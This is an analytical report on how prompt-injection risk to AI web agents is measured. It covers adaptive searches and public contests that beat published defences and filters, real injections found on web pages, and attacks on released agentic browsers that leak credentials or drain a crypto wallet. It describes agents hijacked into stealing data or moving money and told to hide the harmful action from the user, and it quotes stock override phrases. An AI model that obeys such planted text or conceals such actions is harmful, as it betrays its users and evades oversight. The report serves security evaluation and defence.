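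Replay is harder for web agents than for chatbots. A chatbot test needs only a stored message for the new model to answer. But a new web agent may click a different button from the old one and need a page that the stored session doesn't contain. Someone then has to simulate that page, which can bring back the cues that replay was supposed to remove. Anthropic starts some of its simulated tests from real sessions, but sparingly, partly because a record made by one model can look unfamiliar to another.

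Ordinary traffic also contains few attacks. If one page in 100,000 held a planted instruction, a million replayed pages would include about ten. Testers can add attacks to the stored pages, but the planted text would stay the same, whereas a live attacker might change it in response to the new agent.

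## Fixed attack sets compared with attackers who adapt

Tests such as AgentDojo and WASP replay attacks written in advance, whereas a real attacker can change an attack that fails. Researchers have used automated searches and prize contests to attack agents and defences, including some that had done well against fixed lists. Attack success rates rose sharply, in some cases from about 1% to over 95%. The ranking of models mostly stayed the same, but the ranking of defences was less reliable.

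### Defences that had stopped the known attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Against most of the prompt injection defences, they used a search program. A language model proposed an attack, the program tried it and scored the result, and the model then wrote variations on the most promising attempts.

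Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained on examples of injections, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search 96%. The search also got past three filters in over 90% of cases and a fourth, PIGuard, in 71%.

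The search worked better with information about the defence, but it could also succeed without any. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as the result of planted text. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details.

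Some of the increase comes from having more tries, because the search succeeds in a case if any of its attacks works. Nasr and colleagues also did not set out to measure how much effort an attacker needs to beat each defence. A defence that raised the number of tries needed from ten to a thousand would still count as broken.

### Automated search on whole websites

Syros and colleagues built MUZZLE to find attacks on web agents without human help. It first records which parts of each page the agent reads during an ordinary task. It then ranks the places where an outsider could write, plants an instruction in the highest-ranked one and runs the task again. If the attack fails, MUZZLE rewrites the instruction or moves it to another place.

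The main test of MUZZLE used GPT-4o in Browser Use, with 11 combinations of user task and attacker's goal and five full searches for each. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 searches and completed it in 18 (33%). In some of these attacks, a message on a classified-ads site sent the agent to another site to delete part of a database. The agent never finished adding an eavesdropping connection to a code project, which required filling in a long form, although it tried in four of five searches.

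An attacker can run such a search on a local copy of the agent and then post only the finished attack on the real site, so the site's owner would see just one attempt. But the attack may not work on the live site, just as a security tester's results may not hold there.

### Two public contests

In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant, using 208,095 distinct attack texts. To succeed, an attacker's email had to be retrieved by the assistant, get past any filter, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Participants knew how the defences worked and learned which of these steps each attempt had passed, but they never saw the assistant's reply.

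Fewer than 1% of attempts in the first phase passed every step. Getting past the filters partly conflicted with controlling the assistant. The assistant tried to send an email in response to 19% of the attacks the defences flagged, but only 4% of those they missed.

Although few attempts succeeded, many teams eventually did. In the level where participants had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried beat a text classifier. Only 32% beat an "LLM judge", a language model told to look for injections, and 17% beat all the defences at once.

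The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a five-week second phase, in which nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. This is more encouraging for defenders than the results of Nasr and colleagues, who got past every filter they tried, even in combination. But the organisers changed several things together, so the second phase doesn't show which improvement stopped the attackers.

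The other large contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covered more models and more kinds of task. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They wrote text into an email, code file or web page that the agent would read. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final reply to the user.

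About 3% of attack attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the eight scenarios closest to web browsing, the agent saw screenshots of simple websites and used a mouse and keyboard. Attacks in these scenarios succeeded 16.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% of the time against Opus 4.5, about twice each model's rate in scenarios where the agent called tools.

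### Which rankings survive

The models' ranking in Dziemian and colleagues' contest stayed largely stable as participants made more attempts. Anthropic proposed the contest and Anthropic's models did best, but participants saw the models under random names, and most models faced a similar number of attackers.

The researchers later replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the most vulnerable model in the contest, but in the replay it did better (45%) than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Testing with a fixed set of attacks from the contest therefore gave the same best model but a different worst one.

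Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their contest's attacks on models that had not taken part, and compared the results with older benchmarks.

| Model | Fixed benchmarks such as AgentDojo | Replayed contest attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | At most 0.2% | 23% |
| Meta SecAlign | Under 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | About 20% | 58% |

The three models rank in the same order in both columns, but so few models provide only weak evidence. The rates are not comparable between the columns. The replayed attacks had probably already worked on another model, since only about one attempt in nine during the contest made the assistant try to send an email. Still, the older benchmarks clearly exaggerated the gap between the models. GPT-4o's rate was at least 100 times GPT-5's on the fixed attacks, but only about two and a half times as high on the contest attacks.

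The best detector changed between the contest's two phases. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each detector on every attack that had made the assistant try to send an email. The LLM judge caught 99.4% of the first phase's attacks and 96.5% of the second's. The most recent version of TaskTracker, which looks for changes in a model's internal activity after it reads an email, improved from 88.1% to 99.8%. The newer text classifier fell from 68% to 49%. Anyone choosing from the first phase's results alone would have picked the judge, which missed about 17 times as many second-phase attacks as TaskTracker did.

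Rankings are also uninformative when every score is close to zero or 100%. Spotlighting and Meta SecAlign were a percentage point apart on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and about as close under the search. Neither result is a good reason for a buyer to prefer one. A test that limits the attacker's number of tries would be more likely to show a difference between them.

### Attacks that work on other models

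Attacks that beat a strong model often worked on weaker ones, but attacks that beat a weaker model rarely worked on stronger ones. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One suggested explanation is that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to overcome strong safety training. The choice of scenarios may also play a part. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the contest's main rounds, and those 13 may be the easiest to attack on any model. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would help separate the two explanations.

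This pattern affects anyone who tests a strong agent with a public list of attacks. To limit misuse, Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen3 VL and failed on every closed model. A developer who ran these against a leading closed model might record an attack success rate near zero only because the researchers had selected attacks that fail on such models.

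Some attacks also carry over to new tasks. One contestant wrote a family of nearly identical texts that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The texts described the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. An attacker can therefore deliberately encourage the kind of confusion that led Claude models to treat real systems as simulated. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' replays on GPT-4o, email attacks succeeded 58% of the time against the original assistant and 37% of the time against a coding agent. When a language model rewrote the attacks for new goals, 28% succeeded in uploading a file and 45% in deleting a calendar entry.

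### How risk grows with repeated tries

If each try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, this gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. But the average can also be 1% when a few cases are easy to attack and the rest are impossible to attack. The table shows the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded at least once.

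| Tries per case | Every case: 1% chance per try | One case in 10: 10% chance per try; others never | One case in 100: always works; others never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |

One try per case can't distinguish the three situations, so testers need to try each case many times and keep each case's results separate. Repeating the same attack text shows how much the outcome depends on chance, and trying new texts shows whether a case that resisted one attack is vulnerable to another. If attackers learn from their failures, p rises over successive tries, and the formula underestimates the risk.

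The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark by number of tries. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If tries were independent and had the same chance of success in every case, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The reported rates fit a mixture of cases much better. If attacks never succeeded in 37% of cases and succeeded 7.5% of the time per try in the other 63%, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures could also fit these three figures, but under this one another hundred tries would barely raise the success rate.

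The contest data also suggest that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, and attacks succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one success. Participants chose where to focus their effort, which may account for some of the difference.

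In Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, teams that eventually beat the text classifier failed an average of 89 times first, with a standard deviation of 426. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about the same as the average. Some teams therefore got through quickly while others needed hundreds or thousands of attempts, because of differences in skill, level difficulty, or both.

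Chance also affects whether a single attack succeeds. Dziemian and colleagues found that some successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model. They ran each attack only once during the contest, so some recorded successes were lucky and would succeed less often if repeated.

The difference between evenly spread risk and risk concentrated in a few tasks matters most to a particular user who faces repeated attacks, and less to an attacker who will accept any victim. If 1,000 agents with different tasks read a planted comment, an average attack success rate of 1% means about ten compromised agents in both cases.

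### Figures from recent system cards

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's figures for different models come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend.

| Model and setting | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Individual attacks, up to 100 tries per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
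| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Cases broken within 200 tries | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from Anthropic's account of its browser defences. They give the success rate per attack, not the share of test environments in which the attacker eventually succeeded. If attacks were independent, a rate of 1.4% would mean at least one success in about 76% of environments after 100 attacks on each. If the successes were concentrated in a few environments, the share could be far lower.

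The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card, do count whether an attacker ever succeeded. A single try without safeguards worked 17.8% of the time. At that rate, independent tries would have broken nearly every case well before the 200th, so some cases must have been much harder than others. The percentages of cases ever broken match 11 and 8 out of 14, and if the test was that small, one case would change the rate by seven points. In a coding environment, all 200 tries failed even without safeguards.

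Newer models do much better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of the attacks the agent would meet, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate would be 2.3%. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, from September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card.

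A benchmark built from earlier attacks can lack attacks that work on a new model, because attackers may need time to find them. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks that had succeeded against its models. If developers train on those attacks, their models' scores on similar tests will improve more than their resistance to new methods. The researchers plan to hold regular contests with new scenarios, which would reduce this problem.

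### When contests overstate the danger

Contest participants often had more help than an ordinary attacker would. Dziemian and colleagues let them read the conversation before the attack and told them exactly which action to trigger. The organisers also asked developers to switch off extra filters. The paper therefore calls its rates an upper bound on vulnerability to one-turn attacks and warns against treating them as a measure of security in real use.

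The attackers in these tests also had the advantage of feedback. In Nasr and colleagues' tests of filters, the search program received the filter's confidence score after each try. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, teams that beat the LLM judge had first failed about 500 times on average, with no penalty. Someone who sent 500 suspicious emails to one company would risk being noticed and blocked, and someone who posts a comment on a forum may never find out whether an agent read it. Ordinary attackers may therefore give up much sooner.

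Contests can also understate what a determined attacker could do. Dziemian and colleagues' contest lasted three weeks and didn't allow multi-turn attacks. A criminal group with a valuable target could spend longer and test its attacks on its own copy of the agent, as MUZZLE does.

Less skilled attackers can copy attacks that experts publish, but the replays suggest that this threatens users of some models more than others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL still worked between 25% and 64% of the time on the other more vulnerable models, so anyone who found one online could use it against those models without understanding it. To beat Opus 4.5, the same person would have needed an attack that had already beaten a much stronger model than Qwen3 VL.

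## What attacks on deployed agents show

Evidence about attacks on deployed agents comes from scans of public web pages, researchers' tests of released products, and actual thefts. It rarely includes the number of failed attacks, so it can't give an attack success rate for the live web. But it shows what attackers have tried, and it has exposed product weaknesses that testing the model alone could not reveal.

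### Injections already on public pages

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. The company first looked for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page. People then checked the results.

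Most of the remaining injections were pranks, guidance on how to summarise the page, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away. One page was designed to lure agents to a second page that never stops loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others contained instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine. These looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, who had not copied the more advanced methods that security researchers publish. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many pages that represents.

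In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches, partly by hand. Fewer than half the matches were real injections. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million, on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample.

The researchers added about 2,000 pages from two services that scan internet-connected machines. In the combined set of 15,387 injections, the most common wording was a command for the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. More than half the injections were meant to disrupt the AI's work like this, many others were meant to protect content or expose bots, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

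Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Visitors wrote fewer than 2%, on 127 pages, or about one page in ten million. WASP tests only attackers who post on someone else's site. Such attacks may be much more common on social media and behind logins, where strangers write most of the content, but Common Crawl largely omits those pages.

*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes more attacks with a criminal purpose, which Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in the company's own monitoring data. Two sites contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another tried to make them buy running shoes. The most elaborate case was a scam advert for "military glasses", whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI moderator approve it. The hiding methods included invisible text, foreign languages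 and code that assembled the instruction after the page had loaded. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in use.

The two surveys found very different mixes of injections. About 14% of the injections in Unit 42's sample were meant to destroy data, while about 1% of those in Khodayari and colleagues' set contained commands of that sort. Unit 42 found that 38% were visible, but Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible injections among their 15,387. The categories don't match exactly, and a security company's data probably over-represent suspicious sites. Unit 42 also didn't say how many pages it had examined, so its figures can't show how common injections are.

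### What the scans miss

These attacks look crude partly because researchers searched for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Such a search would miss the planted text in Evtimov and colleagues' forum test, which claimed that the upvote button had moved. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to override the AI's task directly, which is unsurprising given their search terms. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* has the same limitation because it also started from a short list of stock phrases.

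Khodayari and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because they would miss disguised wording, new methods and most injections in other languages. They would also miss injections that a site shows only to AI agents while sending an ordinary page to everyone else, including Common Crawl.

But a web agent wouldn't read many of the injections found. At least 45% of those in the Common Crawl sample were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Browsers don't display headers, so an agent that works from screenshots or an accessibility tree wouldn't see them.

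The injections were also often old. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds had an injection in that copy. Site owners probably wrote many of the injections once and left them in place, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker who keeps revising the attack could do.

### From attack success rate to compromises

The number of compromises to expect depends on how often agents meet an injection as well as how often they obey it:

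expected compromises = page visits × share of visited pages with an injection × attack success rate

If one page in 100,000 carries an injection and 5% of injections succeed, a million page visits produce 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.5 compromises on average. A sandbox test can estimate the 5% success rate but not the share of pages that carry an injection, because the testers decide which pages to attack.

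| Share of visited pages with an injection | Attack success rate | Compromises per million visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

Compromises can increase even as sandbox scores improve. If a developer cuts the attack success rate from 5% to 1% but attackers plant 100 times as many injections, users suffer 20 times as many compromises as before.

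The success rate in the formula has to be that of the injections agents actually meet. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 of the injections they had found, asking for a summary of each page. The models followed the injected instructions in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% with the page code. Part of that drop came from models failing to produce a usable answer, often because the code was too long for them. Closed models, such as OpenAI's, followed the instructions in 0.6% of runs across all formats.

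With 0.8 injected pages per 100,000 and a success rate of 0.6%, the formula gives about one success in 20 million page visits. Most of those successes would be spoiled summaries, since that is what most of the injections are written to produce. The models in these runs had no tools, so they could not have sent money.

Neither figure measures a particular user's risk, because people don't visit pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones. But rates were higher for job listings and shopping sites, even among some popular domains, and people might plausibly send agents there.

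### Tests of released browsers

Researchers who test a released product use the developer's own harness, with its real permissions and safeguards, but they still choose the attack and usually invent the victim's data.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added AI agents in January and February 2026. The same-origin policy is a browser rule that stops one website from reading or changing another's content. Without it, a malicious page could read the user's bank account page in another tab. An agent that can see everything the user sees may carry information between sites despite the rule.

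The researchers put simple test pages on two domains and embedded one page inside the other. They asked each agent about the outer page and checked whether it had also read the inner one. They also asked the agent to type into the page and to follow any instructions the page gave.

| Browser agent | Reads embedded content from another site | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|
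| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed a full attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. The user asks for a summary of a malicious page that embeds a page from another site. Following planted instructions, the agent includes the embedded content in its summary and types the summary into a form, which automatically submits it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded page stealing content from the page around it. The reverse attack is more worrying because sites with private data often block other sites from embedding their pages but may well embed adverts.

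Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the access the attack needs, but their models refused to follow the page's instructions. This is weak evidence of safety, because the researchers tried only simple injections and did not look for better ones. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack that, according to Callahan, hijacked all three agents, as well as Atlas and Copilot in Edge.

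The security company LayerX got all six tools it tested, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's browser extension, to leak login details. The user asks the agent to win a puzzle game on a malicious page. The game accepts 5 as the answer to 2 + 2, which teaches the agent that wrong answers are right. It then tells the agent to open another page and copy its contents. That page redirects to the user's private code on GitHub, where LayerX had left a file of test login details, and the agent hands them over to finish the game.

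LayerX reported the attack to the developers between October 2025 and January 2026. By its account, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report, and the three smaller companies didn't reply. Mascellino (2026) covered the results that June in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. The attack worked on all six tools, which shows that each of them could fail. But LayerX, which sells browser security, doesn't say how many times it ran each attack, so the results don't show how often any tool fails.

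### Weaknesses outside the model

Some of these weaknesses lay in the model and some in the product around it. A sandbox test could show whether LayerX's puzzle makes a model stop treating the rules as real. But the theft also required a browser that was logged in to GitHub and let the agent copy private data without asking the user. A sandbox test would reveal this second weakness only if its harness had the same permissions as the product.

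Roesner and Kohlbrenner's results cover two products that ran Claude, Firefox AI Mode and Claude for Chrome. Firefox sends the model only the text of the outer page, so no planted instruction could make Claude reveal the contents of an embedded page. Claude for Chrome could read embedded pages, read passwords that the screen showed as dots, and run its own code inside a page. The two products may have used different versions of Claude, but the difference in what an attacker could reach came largely from the software around the model.

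The agents' memory created another risk. In a series of tests, different pages named animals that "Alice" liked, and Comet later combined the animals into one list. A fake bank site could plant a false phone number in the same way, without injecting any instruction, and the agent could repeat it weeks later. A sandbox that resets before each run erases the memory that this attack depends on.

Another attack would have worked even on a model that resisted every prompt injection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an extension that starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks. It did not check that the click came from a person, so any other extension could forge one and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. The model would have carried out the request because it appeared to come from the user.

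Product tests also go out of date quickly. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's early experiments, Chrome with Gemini could not type into pages, but an update in late January 2026 added that ability before they had finished.

### Thefts with a victim

Lists of incidents often mix demonstrations with real losses. The OECD's incident monitor includes *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), an entry on an attack that Zenity Labs developed. The researchers showed that a malicious calendar invitation could make Comet steal files and passwords, but the entry lists no victims.

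The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), from the same monitor, describes a real theft. An attacker posted a message in Morse code on the social network X that tricked two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring three billion units of a cryptocurrency out of a wallet. The units were worth between $150,000 and $200,000. AMBCrypto reports that a digital token had first unlocked the agent's permission to make transfers. If so, the attacker exploited the way the product granted permissions as well as the model's response to the message. A test that fixed the permissions in advance would have missed the use of the token.

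The blog post *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* counts at least six documented thefts from cryptocurrency agents in 18 months and notes that nobody keeps a public list. Its writers acknowledge that they are not neutral, since they maintain a tool that scans prompts for weaknesses. Cryptocurrency thefts may also be over-represented among known incidents, because outsiders can trace transfers on a public ledger, while email theft leaves no such record.

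Rescana reports that the security company Zscaler and others found websites with injections aimed at AI agents, and payments to a wallet that the attackers controlled. The report doesn't establish whether the money came from hijacked agents, from people fooled by the same sites, or from the attackers' own tests.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A company's agents may have been attacked several times without the company knowing. Suppose 100 employees each use an agent that opens 100 pages a day, for a total of 3.65 million page visits a year. At 0.5 compromises per million visits, the company should expect about 1.8 a year.

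Suppose the company notices one compromise in ten. If compromises are independent, there is an 84% chance that attackers compromise at least one agent during the year, and an 83% chance that the company notices nothing. A year with no detected compromises would therefore be the normal result whether or not an attack had succeeded.

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but there are good reasons to expect the real figure to be low. Attackers can tell the agent to leave the harmful action out of its reply, as contestants had to do in most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios. Users may take an unwanted purchase for a mistake by the agent. Companies that discover an attack may keep it private. Even a developer with full records can overlook serious events, as Anthropic did until it searched its old cybersecurity tests for break-ins.

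Defenders often can't see whether an attack worked. Unit 42 rates injections by what the attacker wanted because it has little information about which methods succeed. A lack of reports is also weak evidence about future attacks, since attackers may not have found agents worth the effort yet. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

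### Should disclosures replace benchmark scores?

Some researchers who attack coding agents in real GitHub workflows argue that the field should produce fewer benchmark scores and more reproducible vulnerability disclosures. An attacker has to start the workflow, get text in front of the model, deceive it, and then reach something worth stealing. Benchmarks mostly test whether the model can be deceived, so the rest of a real system could stop an attack that succeeds in a benchmark.

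These researchers think many published attacks fail for this reason. They cite one report that claimed success against four AI coding tools but demonstrated it on only one. In another case, attackers could reach a company's private projects only because someone had given the agent unusually broad access. Some stolen credentials are also less useful than they appear, because they expire quickly or the provider detects the leak and blocks them.

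Some researchers argue that simulations also miss real attacks. In 2023, a researcher showed that planted text could make a chatbot display an image whose web address contained the user's private conversation. The user's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the conversation to the attacker. No benchmark of the time included software that fetched images this way, so none could have revealed the flaw.

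On this view, a good disclosure specifies the exact model, harness and versions, who can launch the attack, what the agent can see, which credentials it holds and what restrictions apply. It also includes the full attack text, the resulting harm and any failed attempts. In the GitHub comparison, even the best simulator missed most of the attacks that worked live, which supports the complaint about simulations.

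By this standard, LayerX's account is incomplete because it leaves out model versions and failed attempts. Roesner and Kohlbrenner published their prompts and test pages. Developers can also make disclosure difficult. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrates attacks on several products without naming them, because the developers declined to coordinate a disclosure. OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report, saying it lacked a complete prompt injection attack.

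Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that a score has no clear meaning until the testers say what they are comparing and what they are holding fixed. The paper is about agent benchmarks in general, not security disclosures, but its argument is relevant to both. If two models score 62 and 58 in the same harness, the difference is evidence about the models, at least in that harness. If each model runs in its own specially built agent, the scores are for two complete products, and nobody can tell how much the model contributed.

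Zhu and colleagues compare testing a model and testing a product to testing an engine on a bench and a car on a track. Both tests produce valid measurements, but a faster lap doesn't prove that the car has the better engine. They treat robustness as a further question, which testers can answer only by running the same model or product under several conditions chosen in advance, so a single test isn't enough, whether it is live or in a sandbox.

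A controlled test can show that one model follows planted instructions less often than another in a given harness. A reproducible attack on a released browser shows that this version is vulnerable, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. Counting these reports can't rank products either, because researchers may have spent more time on the popular ones. Supporters of disclosure accept that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but they object to quoting a benchmark score as a measure of a whole product's security.

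Disclosures also describe a product at one moment. According to LayerX, OpenAI's fix stops the reported puzzle attack, but that is little evidence that it will stop the next variation or protect the next version of Atlas. Testers who build the disclosed flaw into a sandbox, with the same login, redirect and missing confirmation step, can rerun the attack on every later version and try new wording each time.

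## Estimating live vulnerability from sandbox results

Robotics researchers also rely on simulation, because real trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. They often measure how well a simulator predicts real results, which few testers of web agents do. Some also use a small number of real trials to correct the simulated results. Both methods could work for security tests, but they need live runs, and testers can make only a limited number of those.

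### Scoring a simulator by its predictions

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, argued that programs that do better in a simulator should also do better on a robot, but that the simulator needn't look real. They scanned a room with cardboard obstacles into a simulator and tested nine navigation programs in both the room and the simulator. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

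They scored the simulator with the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between simulated and real results:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) ÷ √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

Here sᵢ is the success rate of program i in simulation, rᵢ is its success rate on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over the programs. With the settings from a 2019 public competition, the coefficient was only 0.18. Nearly every program succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The programs had learned to use a shortcut in which the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, whereas the real robot stopped when it hit a wall.

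Turning off the sliding raised the coefficient to 0.844. That figure is probably a little high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine programs and room. A sandboxed website that lacks a real site's confirmation step could give an agent a similar shortcut.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two weaknesses of this correlation. It can be low when the simulator ranks every program correctly but the scores don't lie on a straight line. It can also change a lot because of noise when the programs are about equally good. A rank correlation solves the first problem, but it treats a swap between two nearly equal programs as seriously as a swap between a good one and a bad one. For SIMPLER, their set of simulated robot tasks, they therefore introduced the mean maximum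 rank violation (MMRV):

violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

For each program, the measure takes the worst error in ranking it against another program, with each error weighted by the difference between the two programs' real success rates (R). It then averages these worst errors over all N programs. A perfect score is zero.

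Suppose attacks on three web agents succeed 10%, 12% and 40% of the time on live sites. If a sandbox reverses the ranking of the first two, its MMRV is (2 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1.3 percentage points. If it reverses the last two instead, its MMRV is (0 + 28 + 28) ÷ 3 = 18.7 points. The rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although only the second mistake would matter much to a buyer.

For six robot programs, SIMPLER had an average MMRV of 0.056 (5.6 points) and an average correlation of 0.924. Li and colleagues got these results by matching the simulator's colours and backgrounds to photographs of the real scene. Matching only some parts didn't help, and one combination made the ranking worse.

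Applying the same measures to Ying and colleagues' jailbreak results for three models, with the two live sites averaged, gives a correlation of 0.35 and an MMRV of 6.7 points. The correlation is low, although the only two models in the wrong order were just 10 points apart on the live sites. With three models and so few live cases, neither figure is reliable.

### A good score may not last

A simulator's score can be much lower with other programs or tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER and two other simulators with real robots, using five newer programs and nine tasks. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects, and calculated the correlation between simulated and real results for each kind of change.

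| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | – | 0.40 |

With only five programs, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the small gap between REALM and VLA-Arena means little. VLA-Arena's results still show why one overall score can mislead. Its ranking of the programs matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but was unrelated to it when the appearance changed. A web sandbox might similarly rank agents accurately on planted comments but inaccurately on pop-ups.

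The simulators that ranked programs most accurately also tended to reproduce the reasons they failed in reality. New objects caused the most trouble on real robots, followed by layout, and REALM reproduced this order. The pattern is tentative because there were only three simulators, but security testers could make the same check. If pop-ups are the most effective attack on live sites but the least effective in the sandbox, the sandbox is probably missing something.

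Briefly retraining the programs on REALM's own data raised its average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. A security tester can't do this, because a retrained agent is no longer the product people use.

*AutoEval* (2025) also found that SIMPLER's accuracy depends on the program being tested. In simulation, one program did very badly at putting a toy aubergine in a sink, but it usually succeeded on the real robot. A sandbox that predicted the behaviour of earlier agents well may therefore need to be checked again for new ones.

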